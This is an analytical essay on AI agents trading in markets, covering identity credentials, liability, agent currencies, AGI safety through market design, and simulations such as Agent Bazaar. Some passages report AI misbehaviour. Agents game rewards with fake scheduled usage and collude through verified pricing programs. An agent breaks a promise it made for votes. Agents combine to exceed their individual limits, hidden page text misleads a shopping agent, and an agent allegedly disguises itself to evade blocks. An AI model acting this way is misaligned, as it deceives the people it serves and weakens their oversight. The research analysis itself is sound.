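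One of the models they review, by Ely and Szentes, shows what can happen when nobody can tell agents apart. Machines can produce either goods for people or copies of themselves, and some "mutant" machines tend to multiply faster than one for one. If buyers can't perfectly distinguish the mutants from machines that work properly, the mutants take over, and in every stable outcome people end up consuming nothing. No current market resembles this, but the model highlights an assumption of ordinary price theory, that buyers can tell what they are paying for.

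Even a customer may not know whose interests her agent serves. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, warn of "shadow principals", such as model providers or advertisers, who influence an agent that supposedly works for its user. They think transparency solves only part of this problem. A register of agents could truthfully name the customer as the principal while a hotel chain pays the developer to make the agent favour its rooms.

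### Selig's questions

On 28 October 2026 Michael Selig, the chairman of the CFTC, raised several of these issues in Washington. The CFTC had announced the event as the first in a series of public roundtables, and Targeted News Service circulated his speech the next day as *Remarks at Frontier Forum on Super Intelligence*. His example, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026), was a fridge that stakes ether and puts the rewards towards groceries. (Staking means locking up cryptocurrency to help run its network, in return for a payment.)

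Selig asked whether the developer of an AI trading agent would have to register, who is responsible for what the agent does, and how regulators could identify the customer behind its trades. He said the current framework assumes regulators can identify each participant and its role. He also thought agents might benefit small traders by giving them the kind of risk management large institutions have.

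It can be hard to tell whether a developer is giving trading advice. People who give paid advice on trading derivatives generally have to register with the CFTC. Suppose the fridge also sells ether futures to protect the grocery money against a fall in ether's price. The developer only sold a tool if the owner chose those trades, but looks more like an adviser if the software chose them, even though the developer may never learn what trades took place. Foster and Sherman had asked the SEC a similar question in June. *CFTC Chair Details Plan to "Future Proof" Derivatives Markets* reports that Selig had already told his staff to write guidance on whether developers of "non-custodial" software, which never holds customers' money, have to register.

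Selig did not propose a rule at the forum. The agenda listed topics but no proposals (EconoTimes, *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading*, 2026), and he asked the industry for its views (Law360, *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*). He had seemed closer to rulemaking in May, when he said the agency might regulate the use of AI by exchanges and other regulated entities (Corso, *CFTC's Selig Says AI Regulations May Be On The Horizon*, 2026). His speech is good evidence that a major regulator doubts whether its framework fits agents, but it doesn't show which remedy he prefers.

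His question about customers suggests a duty known as know-your-agent, named after the know-your-customer checks that banks do before opening an account. A broker or seller would have to identify an agent and its principal before letting the agent transact.

### How an agent would prove whom it acts for

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues propose giving an identifier to each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, as well as recording facts about the model as a whole. They compare this to aircraft maintenance, where a mechanic needs to know both which Boeing 747 has a fault and what is true of every 747. Two instances of one model can behave quite differently because their instructions, tools and data differ.

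Suppose a bakery wants an agent to buy flour. The company that runs the agent starts a new instance, gives it an identifier and creates a pair of cryptographic keys for it. The agent's software keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check that a signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the message since it was signed.

The bakery's bank, which has already checked who owns the bakery, then issues a credential, a short signed statement that the agent with this public key acts for this bakery. The bakery adds a signed mandate that allows the agent to spend up to $2,000 on flour until Friday.

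When the agent contacts a flour mill, the mill's software verifies the signatures on both documents. It also sends the agent a random number to sign with its private key, which a thief who had only copied the documents wouldn't have. It then compares the order with the mandate and checks whether anyone has withdrawn either document.

The bakery can revoke the mandate if the agent starts ordering sugar, and the bank can revoke the credential if somebody steals the key. Later checks then fail, but revocation doesn't undo earlier purchases, and sellers don't notice it until they next check. A mill that downloads the list of revoked credentials once a day could keep accepting bad orders for nearly 24 hours after a revocation.

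These checks establish who authorised the agent and within what limits, but not whether the agent understood its instructions or even which model is running, since different software could use the same key. Chan and a partly different group of co-authors, including Hadfield, proposed a wider set of tools in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025). Some would link actions to agents and the people behind them, others would shape how agents interact, and others would detect harmful actions and reverse them where possible. An identifier would then also help after a bad order, because the mill would know whom to contact.

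### Algorithm codes in European trading

The EU has required a limited form of agent identity since January 2018. Investment firms must give each trading algorithm an ID code and include it in the transaction reports they send to their national regulator by the end of the next working day. One field identifies the person or algorithm that made the investment decision, and another the one that executed it. A report might show that algorithm A17 decided to sell 5,000 shares and algorithm X4 carried out the sale. Each ID code must be unique to one set of program code or one trading strategy, and the firm can't later reuse it for another.

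This precedent shows that identification can become routine among licensed firms with compliance departments, but a supervisor would learn much less from such codes about language-model agents. Each firm invents its own codes, so two firms using the same model would report different codes, and nothing in the reports would show the connection. It is also unclear whether an agent needs a new code when its developer updates the model but the firm changes neither its own software nor its strategy. The simplest improvement would be to add fields for the underlying model and its version, and to require them for customers' agents too. A broker could fill them in only if the customer or the agent supplied the information.

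### One purchase, four signed records

Payment companies have gone further than regulators. In September 2025, Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open set of technical rules for purchases by agents, with support from more than 60 companies, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal. The protocol uses signed mandates much like the bakery's.

Suppose a hiker wants black boots in size 41 for at most $150 and won't be available to approve the purchase. In the version published in 2025, her agent turns the request into an Intent Mandate, which contains her conditions, an expiry time and a plain-language summary of how the agent understood her request. She reads it and signs it with a key on her phone.

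The agent finds a pair for $140. The shop returns a signed cart that lists the exact boots, the price, the delivery details and the refund terms. Its signature commits it to sell on those terms. Because the cart meets the hiker's conditions, the agent can complete a Cart Mandate on her behalf. If she were present, she would sign the cart herself. A shop that is unsure whether the boots match her request can ask her to come back and confirm. The card network and her bank then receive a Payment Mandate, which records that an agent took part and whether she was present, and the bank approves or declines the payment.

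These records would settle many ordinary disputes. If brown boots arrive, the shop's signed cart proves it promised black ones. If the agent paid $190, the Intent Mandate proves it exceeded its authority. If the hiker claims she never asked for boots, her signature on the Intent Mandate is strong evidence against her, unless somebody else controlled her phone. If she approved the $190 boots on her screen, the signed Cart Mandate would defeat a complaint about the price.

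But suppose the boots are black, size 41 and under $150, and they leak. She had assumed that any hiking boots would be waterproof, and neither she nor the agent wrote this down. The restatement gave her a chance to notice the omission, but many people won't read it closely. The records don't help her, because every signature is valid even though the boots are wrong. They are equally unhelpful if the agent overlooked a better pair, if hidden text on the shop's page misled it, or if its developer earns a commission from the shop. Who bears the loss when an agent breaks its mandate depends on contracts, card-network rules and consumer law, not on the records.

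Consumer law may need changes to deal with such cases. In the UK, a bank normally has to refund a payment that its customer didn't authorise. The $190 purchase looks unauthorised because it exceeded the mandate, while the purchase of the leaky boots looks authorised. UK rules on online payments generally link the customer's security check to a specific amount and payee, which is difficult when the customer tells an agent to buy later from whichever shop is cheapest. The Treasury's planned consultation could address this problem. According to Breeden, the Bank of England is leading the design of a new retail payment system that should support purchases by agents.

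Breeden also warned of fragmentation and "walled gardens". OpenAI and Stripe have published their own protocol for purchases by agents, and Visa and Mastercard have each developed a scheme. If a shop accepts only one of them, a valid mandate under another can't be used there, and the company behind the most popular scheme gains power over shops and agents.

### Who should pay for a bad order

Identification lets the injured party know whom to sue, but lawmakers still have to decide who should be liable. In an invented case, a florist asks an ordering service for 1,000 tulips, and the service's agent, which runs on a large developer's model, orders 100,000 at 60 cents each. The grower has no reason to doubt the order and cuts the flowers, which nobody else will buy. The loss is $60,000. The florist's company has $10,000 and the ordering service has $20,000, so only the developer, which has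 billions, could cover the full loss.

The service could have installed a program that holds back unusually large orders. Suppose this check costs $1,000 a year and reduces the yearly chance of such a loss from 5% to 1%. It is clearly worth installing, because it prevents an expected loss of $2,400 a year (4% of $60,000), but whether anyone installs it depends on who has to pay for the loss.

| Who pays | Grower recovers | Yearly saving to the payer from the check | Likely result |
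|---|---|---|---|
| Florist (principal) | $10,000 | $400 | No check, as the florist doesn't run the software |
| Ordering service (deployer) | $20,000 | $800 | No check, as it costs more than it saves |
| Developer | $60,000 | $2,400 | Check only if the developer can make the service install it |
| Insurer, with premiums based on risk | $60,000 | $2,400 | Service installs the check to get a lower premium |
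| Fund, with the same levy on every service | $60,000 | $2,400, shared among all members | Probably no check |

The florist has the least control. It can set a spending limit if the service offers one, but it can't test the model or rewrite the software. Liability would mainly encourage the florist to choose a careful service, but a small business can hardly judge which services are careful.

The ordering service is best able to prevent the harm, but it can't lose more than the $20,000 it owns, so it ignores the other $40,000. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. Deployer liability works much better for a bank than for a start-up, so supporters of special rules want deployers to hold a minimum amount of capital or buy insurance.

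The developer can pay, and a correction to its model could benefit thousands of services at once. But it doesn't see the florist's usual orders, so it can't easily tell a mistaken order from one placed to prepare for spring weddings. The developer could make the check a condition of using its model. A developer that has published its model for anyone to download can't enforce that condition, because it can't withdraw the copies.

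Compulsory insurance does best in this example, provided the insurer charges according to risk. Ignoring the insurer's own costs, the premium is $3,000 without the check and $600 with it, so the service saves $2,400 in premiums by spending $1,000 on the check. A fund with a flat levy compensates the grower equally well but gives the service almost no reason to be careful. Insurers would need records of past failures to set sensible premiums, which is an argument for identifiers and incident reports.

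Insurers of AI agents would also risk receiving many claims at once, which car insurers mostly don't. Car accidents are largely independent of each other, but a faulty model update could cause thousands of bad orders on the same day. The resulting claims might bankrupt the insurer, so the scheme would need reinsurance or a public guarantee for very large losses.

The UK's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 combines several of these options. When an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and can then claim from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. A similar rule for agents would spare the grower an argument about whether the model or the ordering software caused the mistake. This arrangement seems the most promising for commercial agents that can commit large sums, though it is untested in any comparable market.

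EU law does not fill the gap. The revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, but it compensates only individuals, for injury, damaged property and lost data, so a business left with unsold tulips could not claim under it. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025.

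Giving agents legal status wouldn't change these results much. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, along with a register, compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the following year, partly because the status could shield manufacturers from liability. Trading agents raise the same concern. If an agent is a legal person with $1,000, its owner can collect the profits in good years and abandon it after a large loss. A minimum capital requirement would reduce this danger, but lawmakers could impose the same requirement on the deployer.

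### Privacy and what rivals could learn

A permanent identifier could let shops link everything a person buys. Signed mandates make this worse because they also record what the person wanted. A partial remedy is to let the agent prove only what the seller needs to know, such as that a bank has verified the person and that the mandate covers $140. The bank would keep the person's name and disclose it under a court order. This limits what shops learn, but the bank might still learn of each purchase if sellers contact it to check whether a credential has been revoked. Sellers could instead download a general list of revoked credentials, although the list might be slightly out of date.

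Businesses have their own reasons to keep their agents' identities secret. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which some agents obtained much better deals than others. A seller who can see which model a buyer uses could hold out for a higher price if that model negotiates poorly. On an exchange, a rival who could recognise a fund's agent could work out its strategy. European algorithm codes avoid this problem because they go to the regulator and not to other traders.

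Too much disclosure might even help sellers to collude. Hadfield and Koh describe agents that can read each other's source code and act on what they find. The two cable shops each earn $32 a day when both charge $6 and $36 when both charge $8. Both could run a program that charges $8 if the rival runs the same program and $6 otherwise. A shop that switched to a program that undercuts would immediately face a rival charging $6 and could earn at most $32, so neither gains by switching. The high price holds even in a single round, with no threat of a later price war. This works only if each shop can verify the other's program, which a badly designed identification scheme could make possible. That risk is a strong reason to give supervisors detailed technical information and competitors much less.

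### Small developers, borrowed identities and swarms

Registration has fixed costs, such as audits and lawyers, that a large developer can afford but a student who builds an agent at home probably can't. Open-source developers have a further difficulty because strangers can modify and run their software without telling them. If they were liable for every copy, many would stop publishing.

A sensible scheme would therefore register whoever runs an agent, and only above some level of spending or risk. The student would not need a licence to let an agent buy groceries with her own money, and her bank could supply the credential. If she used the agent to manage strangers' savings, she would have to register, as a human manager often must. But many small agents running on the same faulty open model could still cause considerable harm together, even if each was too small for its operator to have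 to register.

Owners could also lend their identities. Criminals already pay people for the use of their bank accounts, despite decades of know-your-customer checks, and they would surely pay for verified agents too. Making owners liable for what their borrowed agents do would discourage some lending, but not by owners who have nothing to lose. Identification can make fraud more expensive and easier to trace, but won't eliminate it.

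The problem of one business creating many agents is easier to handle. If the bakery can create a thousand agents, a limit of $2,000 per agent permits $2 million of orders. The limit should instead apply to the bakery's total spending across all its agents. Sellers would then need to share a running total or rely on the bank to keep one. If the bank kept it, the bank would again learn more about the bakery's purchases.

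### Amazon v. Perplexity

Identification also makes it easier for a platform to keep out competitors' agents. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet, whose agent can enter a customer's Amazon account and shop for her. Amazon sued Perplexity in federal court in California in November 2025, alleging that Comet's agent disguised itself as an ordinary Chrome browser and that Perplexity had evaded Amazon's attempts to block it. The claims rest on federal and state laws against unauthorised computer access.

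Perplexity argued that the agent acts with the customer's permission and should be able to do whatever she can. It accused Amazon of protecting its advertising and its own shopping assistant. A commercial motive is plausible, because advertisers pay for human attention, and Stocker and Lehr point out that agents break the link between that attention and a website's content. An agent that picks the cheapest suitable cable isn't influenced by a sponsored one at the top of the page.

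On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. She found that Amazon was likely to prove that Perplexity had entered password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. Her reasoning follows a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision that users' consent was no longer enough once Facebook had told a company to stay out. The Ninth Circuit put the injunction on hold later in March, and neither order decided the merits.

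Amazon has a good argument against letting agents disguise themselves. A shop that can't recognise agents can't investigate a malfunctioning one or tell a customer's agent from a thief's. But an agent that identifies itself is also easy to block. If the law requires identification and lets platforms refuse any agent they like, customers may have to use the platform's own agent or none at all.

Open banking offers a way to separate the two issues. Banks in the EU and the UK must let licensed payment and budgeting apps access a customer's account with the customer's consent. The apps identify themselves with digital certificates, and a bank can refuse access only for justified reasons, such as suspected fraud. A similar rule for large marketplaces would require agents to identify themselves and stop marketplaces from excluding them merely because they compete with the marketplaces' own agents.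 Marketplaces would reasonably object that agents can overload their servers and reduce the advertising income that pays for the site. They could charge agents for access to cover these costs, as long as their own agents paid the same charge.

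## The view that the market itself must be designed for agents

A market can work badly even when every agent serves its principal faithfully. Identities and liability rules do little about this, because they help mainly when an agent exceeds its mandate or makes a mistake. Some researchers conclude that better agents are not enough, and that the rules of exchange must also help keep markets aligned with human intentions.

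Suppose 100 households each need a plumber, and each quote takes $1 worth of a plumber's time. When every household asks three plumbers, quotes add $3 to the cost of each job, and plumbers recover that $3 through their prices. One household's agent then asks all 100 plumbers and finds one who charges $30 less. The 97 extra quotes cost plumbers $97, but they spread this over 100 jobs, so the household pays about $1 of it and is $29 better off.

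Every other agent has the same reason to ask every plumber for a quote. Once they all do, each household still saves $30, but the quotes have raised every price by $97, so each household is $67 worse off than at the start. A household whose agent goes back to three quotes loses its $30 saving and still pays nearly all of the increase. A fee of $1 per request, paid to the plumber, would solve the problem, because an agent would then ask for another quote only if that quote was likely to save more than $1.

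Economists call the design of such rules mechanism design. In United Nations University's *The AI Rules Are Being Rewritten By The Players Themselves* (2026), Tshilidzi Marwala argues that designers must build alignment into the rules as well as the model. He adds that designers traditionally look for rules that make honesty the best strategy, but agents that learn may find strategies the designers never considered.

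Simulations give the argument some support. Lynne Kiesling, an economist who writes the blog Knowledge Problem, describes one by Imas and Krishnan in which congestion cut welfare by 88% once everybody used an agent. The agents didn't develop a price mechanism on their own, but one introduced by the researchers recovered most of the gains. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) starts from a similar problem, that self-interested agents who deal with each other repeatedly tend to cheat until the gains from trade collapse.

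### Virtual Agent Economies

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) classifies markets of agents by origin and permeability. A market is intentional if somebody set it up for agents, and emergent if it grew out of many separate decisions to use them. It is permeable if events in the market and in the human economy easily affect each other. A closed university trial in which agents trade play money is intentional and impermeable. The agents that trade real shares for Robinhood's customers are close to an emergent and permeable market, since nobody planned a market of agents and every trade involves real money.

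The authors, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, expect the second kind to spread by default. They acknowledge that a fully permeable, emergent agent economy is the existing economy with AI agents in it. Its permeability depends on the choices of many people and firms, so no single company or regulator can reduce it.

One proposal is to give agents their own currency, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money. If two people's assistants want the same hotel room, the one that gives way could receive credits from the other and spend them later on something its user cares about more. A crash in the value of the credits would also do less damage outside the agent market than a crash in shares, at least if few people had put their savings into them.

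### An auction in money and in credits

The group's proposal for sharing scarce resources is based on an auction imagined by the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in which everyone starts with equal purchasing power. Agents would bid for things like computing time or access to data, and each person would receive the same number of credits for her agent to spend.

Suppose Ann is rich, Ben is poor, and both want time on a powerful shared computer that is available on Monday and Tuesday. Each day is auctioned separately, and the higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid. Ben needs Monday badly because he has a deadline on Tuesday morning, while Ann only slightly prefers Monday.

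| Auction | Ann's bids (Monday, Tuesday) | Ben's bids (Monday, Tuesday) | Result | Credits left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $100, $60 | $15, $5 | Ann gets both days for $20 | None used |
| 100 credits each | 60, 40 | 80, 20 | Ben gets Monday for 60, Ann gets Tuesday for 20 | Ann 80, Ben 40 |
| 100 credits each, stronger agent for Ann | 79, 21 | 80, 20 | Ben gets Monday for 79, Ann gets Tuesday for 20 | Ann 80, Ben 21 |

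In the money auction, Ann wins both days because she has more to spend. With equal credits, each person gets the day that matters more to them. The result also passes Dworkin's envy test, which is met when no one would rather have another person's purchases and leftover currency. If the honest bids show what each day is worth in credits, Ben values his own share at 120 (80 for Monday plus 40 left over) and Ann's at 100. Ann likewise values her own share at 120 and Ben's at 100.

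The last row shows what a stronger model could still gain. Ann's agent has predicted from earlier auctions that Ben will bid 80 and 20. It bids 79 for Monday, expecting to lose, only to make Ben pay more. If unspent credits carry over and everyone receives another 100 the following week, Ann starts that week with 180 and Ben with 121 instead of 140. The result still passes the envy test, by one credit. A wrong guess would leave Ann overpaying for Monday, but a model that predicts well can use the trick often. Making credits expire would remove the advantage, but Ben could then no longer save up for an important week.

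A better model may also get more done in an hour of computing time, and equal credits don't correct for that. Tomašev and colleagues admit both problems, and add that people without agents would have no say in such an auction. They suggest requiring proof, such as an iris scan, that each account belongs to a different person, because someone who invents ten identities could otherwise claim ten allowances. Ben might also prefer $30 to his Monday slot. If he can sell his credits to Ann, both may be happier, but the computer would again go to whoever has more money. Banning the sale would protect his equal share but stop him from buying something he needs more.

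### Markets directed at public goals

The paper also proposes directing some agent markets at public goals, an idea from the economist Mariana Mazzucato's work on "mission economies". It suggests small trials first, such as running a campus electricity grid or sharing irrigation water in a farming district. On the campus, agents for each building might earn credits for moving electricity use out of the evening peak.

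Agents may pursue the reward without serving the goal. An agent that earns a credit for every kilowatt-hour it moves out of the evening could schedule evening use that nobody needs and then cancel it. The campus would pay for savings that never happened, even though the agent had followed the rule. Tomašev and colleagues list this kind of reward hacking among the open problems. They also report criticisms of human mission economies, including that officials favour certain industries and that progress on one goal can set back another. Agents might make coordination easier, but they don't help people agree on which mission to choose.

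### When no single agent is dangerous

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), largely the same group, apply market design to a more speculative danger in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They think artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear as a patchwork of less capable agents. Most safety research assumes it will first appear as one system. In a market, an agent can buy the skills it lacks. One agent could collect company filings, another extract the figures, another run the analysis and a coordinator write the report, although none could do the whole job alone.

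Tests of single agents might miss this. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) similarly argues that agents which each stay within their own limits may exceed them collectively once they delegate and combine their work. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore also monitor the whole network, for instance for groups of agents that keep solving tasks none could solve alone.

They propose four layers of defence: market rules, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation, including insurance. The market rules include deposits that an agent's owner loses if the agent behaves harmfully, and charges for burdens the agent places on others. For example, an agent that fills a shared database with near-copies of existing text makes every other agent's searches worse, so it would pay a fee that rises with the similarity. An entry that is 95% redundant would be expensive.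 They concede that duplicates are sometimes useful, and that each kind of market would need its own way of estimating what information is worth.

How much several layers help depends on whether they fail independently. If each of the four misses one harmful act in ten, and the misses are unrelated, only one harmful act in 10,000 gets past all of them. But the proposal relies on AI systems to watch agents and to judge whether they have fulfilled contracts. If those systems run on the same model as the traders, a trick that works on one may work on all of them, and the share of harmful acts that get through could be much closer to one in ten.

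### Agent Bazaar

The most direct test of these ideas is a simulation from Princeton. In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) use it to measure what they call economic alignment. An economically aligned agent contributes to smooth, stable markets and protects people from exploitation or fraud.

In the first scenario, five firms run by language models sell an identical product for 365 simulated days. Each firm starts with $500 and pays $1 per unit, plus $2 a day in overheads. About 30 customers arrive each day, look at one, three or five firms, and buy from the cheapest. A firm that runs out of cash closes permanently.

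When customers compared three firms, the results depended heavily on the model running the firms. Each model controlled five firms in each of three runs. Firms run by Gemini 3 Flash undercut each other until they sold below cost, and 13 of the 15 went bankrupt. The survivors then charged about 3.4 times the unit cost. With GPT 5.4, 10 of the 15 firms went bankrupt and the final price was about 3.7 times cost. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, no firms went bankrupt and prices settled at about 1.9 times cost.

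The researchers then told some firms to act as "stabilizing firms" by keeping a steady price above cost and not matching competitors' price cuts. When customers saw only one firm each, having three such firms out of five brought bankruptcies down to 20% or less for every model. When customers compared three, Gemini's bankruptcies fell to 7% only when all five firms followed the instruction. GPT's bankruptcies were above 80% with three such firms, which is higher than with none, though the difference is only a few firms.

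When customers compared all five firms' prices, more than 65% of firms went bankrupt under every model, even if all five had the stabilising instruction. This is probably because the cheapest firm then wins every customer, even if it is only a cent cheaper. The others sell nothing, and their $500 covers $2 a day for only 250 days, so they can fail without anyone selling below cost. This matters for real markets because shopping agents are good at checking every price.

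The second scenario is a used-car market with twelve sellers and twelve buyers that runs for 50 rounds. One dishonest principal controls three, six or nine of the sellers and advertises poor cars as better ones. Buyers rate sellers after each purchase. When fewer than 30% of a false seller's recent ratings are positive, the principal drops that identity and starts a new one with a good reputation. Computer scientists call this use of many false identities a Sybil attack.

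With three false sellers, the fraudster took less than 5% of revenue. With nine, it took 10 to 17%, even though three quarters of the sellers were false, so buyers were already avoiding most of the fraud. Purchases also fell from about ten a round to six. In the test with six false sellers, a prompt telling buyers to check prices and reputations against the descriptions cut the fraudster's share of revenue by roughly 30%. An identity rule could probably do more, because the scheme depends on replacing a ruined reputation for free.

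### What training achieved

Karten and colleagues also trained a small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, by rewarding it for good market outcomes. Training for the price-war scenario took about a day on a single processor. The scenario's stability score, which combines bankruptcies and price swings, rose from 0.39 to 0.64 out of 1. When the trained model ran some of the firms, 68% of their ordinary competitors survived, compared with none before. In the car market, the trained buyer detected 92% of false sellers, up from 88%.

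The trained model scored 0.79 on an overall measure that averages stability, honesty, market survival and profit, the highest of 20 models. The untrained version scored 0.47, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.60 and GPT 5.4 scored 0.38. Larger models did not reliably do better. The ranking is weaker evidence of the trained model's ability than it seems, because the model was trained in the same simulated markets used to score it, against opponents that never adapted.

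A simulation of this size can show that a failure is possible and that the choice of model can matter, but not how often real markets would fail. The researchers suspect that real complexity makes the failures worse, but it seems at least as likely to make price wars less severe. Real products differ, so a shop that charges slightly more usually keeps some customers, as the two cable shops do. The paper's profit formula also deducts 5% of a firm's cash each period, which leaves little in reserve for a price war.

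### A price floor or a cartel

A group of sellers that keep prices up and refuse to follow a discount resembles a cartel. How much this harms customers depends largely on the price floor. If the firms share 30 sales a day equally, each sells six units and needs about $1.33 per unit to cover its costs and overheads. A rule against selling below $1.33 protects firms from ruin, and customers lose little beyond some unsustainable bargains. In the stable runs, however, prices ranged from $1.45 to $2.69, and at the top of that range customers paid about twice what the firms needed to survive.

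The instruction isn't collusion in the sense usually meant in this dispute, because nobody punishes a firm that undercuts. The stabilising firms keep their price and let the cheaper one take the sales. But if five competitors agreed to use the same instruction, they would probably be fixing prices. It is less clear whether they would be if they each bought an agent that the same developer had trained to behave this way. In the collusion experiments discussed later, agents set prices too high, so a price floor could make that problem worse while solving another.

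This risk is easy to miss because the scoring's "welfare" component is the share of firms that survive, not what customers gain. Five firms that held a steady monopoly price would score very well on stability, survival and profit. Anyone who adopts economic alignment as a standard should add the price customers pay to the score, because otherwise training could reward a cartel.

### Trade without economic instructions

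Designers also need to know what agents will do when nobody tells them how to trade. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) put six identical agents in a simulated world with a limited supply of energy. Each agent started with 38 units, used three a day plus a little more for every call to its model, and dropped out at zero. Agents could earn energy by solving the three computer security puzzles available each day. They could also send messages, vote for a leader and give each other energy, but had no instructions about strategy.

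In twelve such worlds, agents running on GPT or DeepSeek models made 86 transfers, including 18 loans. The transfers totalled about 14% of the energy the agents earned. Many were rescues, including 32 that gave an agent enough energy to cover the next day's charge when it would otherwise have fallen short. Agents also traded promises. One promised another a puzzle in return for its vote, but after winning the election it gave the puzzles to others, and it later admitted breaking its promise.

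In half of these worlds, the elected leader decided who got the puzzles, and in the other half a program assigned them at random. Giving the leader this control made the agents more unequal, but it also reduced the number of days on which nobody received a task. In four other worlds, running out of energy had no consequences. Transfers fell to one, from 41 in the matching worlds, but agents still contested elections and promised puzzles.

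The experiment supports the view that rules matter more than labels. Renaming the political roles changed little, but changing what energy could be used for almost ended the transfers. The experiment doesn't show that agents invent markets from nothing, because the researchers supplied the means of payment, the elections and the scarcity, and the models had learned from human writing about loans and votes. The agents also had no principals whose interests they could serve or betray.

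The finding that agents don't trade without work to do is weaker still. It rests on a single world, where agents made no transfers. All six agents still had energy left when they dropped out, because they had hit a limit on model calls. A gift of energy wouldn't have kept any of them in, so there was little reason to make one.

### Public goals in an agent's objectives

Another way to protect a market is to change what each agent tries to achieve. Breeden suggested that central banks could explore whether agents' objectives might include public policy goals, but didn't say which ones. This work would be part of simulations the Bank of England is developing with the Bank for International Settlements' innovation hub and Germany's Bundesbank.

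Suppose 1,000 savers each hold £10,000 of the same shares when bad news arrives. If all their agents sell at once, each saver loses £2,000. If the agents spread their sales over a week, each loses £800. But a saver whose agent sells immediately while the others wait loses only £200. So savers who can choose will buy an agent that sells immediately, even though each wants the other 999 agents to wait.

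The goal would therefore have to bind nearly everyone. The same saver might vote for such a rule, because losing £800 is better than losing £2,000. She could still object that her agent would be working partly for the central bank. An investment adviser legally required to act in her best interest would also have a problem, unless the law made an exception.

It is also hard to say who should set the goals. A central bank has expertise in financial stability, but choosing how much a saver should lose to protect others is a political decision. Leaving that decision to developers would give a few companies hidden influence over markets. Stability also isn't always desirable. If a company has faked its accounts, its share price should fall, and agents that sell slowly to avoid a panic keep the price too high for people who are still buying.

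A visible limit on trading seems better than a public goal built into the model. A rule that no agent may sell more than a certain share of a day's trading is crude, but unlike a language model's aims, anyone can read it and an exchange can check that agents follow it.

### What designers can't know

The oldest objection to designed markets comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that prices bring together knowledge scattered among millions of people, much of which no planner could collect. More computing power doesn't remove the difficulty. Marginal Revolution's *AIs and Spontaneous Order* (2025) argues that prices don't exist for a computer to gather until people compete for scarce resources.

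In the plumbing example, a fee of $1 worked because a quote cost exactly $1 to prepare. A regulator wouldn't know that figure, and it would differ between a dripping tap and a new bathroom. A $20 fee would leave people with too few quotes, while a five-cent fee would barely reduce the number of requests. Letting each plumber set a fee solves much of this problem, since plumbers know their own costs and those who charge too much lose customers.

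Mises Wire's *When AI Agents Trade with AI Agents, Price Discovery Dies* rejects markets of agents altogether. It argues that two agents with preset objectives only work out what those objectives already imply, so trade between them is closer to central planning than to a market. Its main evidence is online advertising, where programs have long bought from other programs and where, by its figures, fraud takes 20 to 30% of spending.

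The argument goes too far. Even if each agent's objectives are fixed, neither side of a trade knows the other's limits, and the price at which thousands of agents trade reveals information that no single agent had. People also look at what their agents bought and change the instructions. Advertising fraud better supports the narrower claim that sellers will game whatever measure a buying agent relies on.

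Kiesling's version of the Hayekian argument is more persuasive. On Knowledge Problem, she argues that agents move the knowledge problem into the relationship between people and their agents. People often discover what they want only when they see a result they dislike. She helped build a trial platform for local electricity trading in which thermostats and car batteries bid according to their owners' preferences, and each device adjusts its power use to the resulting price. That market is thoroughly designed, but its designers set the bidding rules and let the bids determine the price.

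The Hayekian criticism is therefore strongest against proposals that need somebody to know the right answer, such as what a mission's goals should be or how much to tax redundant data. It is much weaker against rules that let people put their own price on a cost, or that stop one seller from posing as several.

### Traders who leave

A designed market also has to keep its participants. If safety checks raise the cost of an agent's service from $1.00 to $1.10 and buyers can't tell which agents are safe, sellers that run the checks lose business. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this danger and propose safety certificates that would let certified sellers charge more. But a buyer gains little from a certificate if an unsafe agent would mostly harm other people, and agents that search for the lowest price will often choose an uncertified seller.

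Taxes on trading have this problem too. Sweden taxed share trades from 1984 to 1991, and much of the trading in its largest companies moved to London. Agents could move faster than brokers, since switching marketplaces may take them only a few lines of code.

Some traders would stay if the designed market offered something they couldn't get elsewhere, such as refunds or reliable information about sellers' records. Governments could also ban dealings with unregistered agents, an option Tomašev and colleagues mention. A ban would probably work best on firms that need licences and bank accounts anyway, but it would do little to stop two agents from trading computing time privately across a border.

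### How far a market can be separate

Even if traders stay in the market, its problems may spread outside it. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a fully sealed agent economy would be useless, because its value comes from affecting the real world. Their later paper calls this the leakage problem. Every channel that makes the market useful can also carry harm out of it, as when an agent that can book real hotel rooms books the wrong one.

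Private contracts can link an agent currency to the human economy in ways its designers never planned. Suppose a start-up holds a million agent credits, officially usable only for computing time. A lender accepts them as security for a $500,000 loan because it could use the computing time itself. When agents rush to sell credits and the price halves, the lender demands its money back and the start-up lays off staff. Currency controls would not have prevented this, because nobody exchanged credits for dollars.

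Partial separation can still limit losses, particularly in a small trial where the organisers know every participant and can pay for mistakes. It becomes harder to maintain as the market grows, because more people outside come to depend on it. A campus can switch off its electricity trial for a week and go back to ordinary bills much more easily than a city could switch off agents it relied on for power, deliveries and water.

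## The view that people should keep approving what agents do

Some people want every use of agents to be as easy to stop as that campus trial. They argue that until an agent has proved reliable, it should have a narrow mandate, its actions should be reversible where possible, and a person should approve any high-stakes action.

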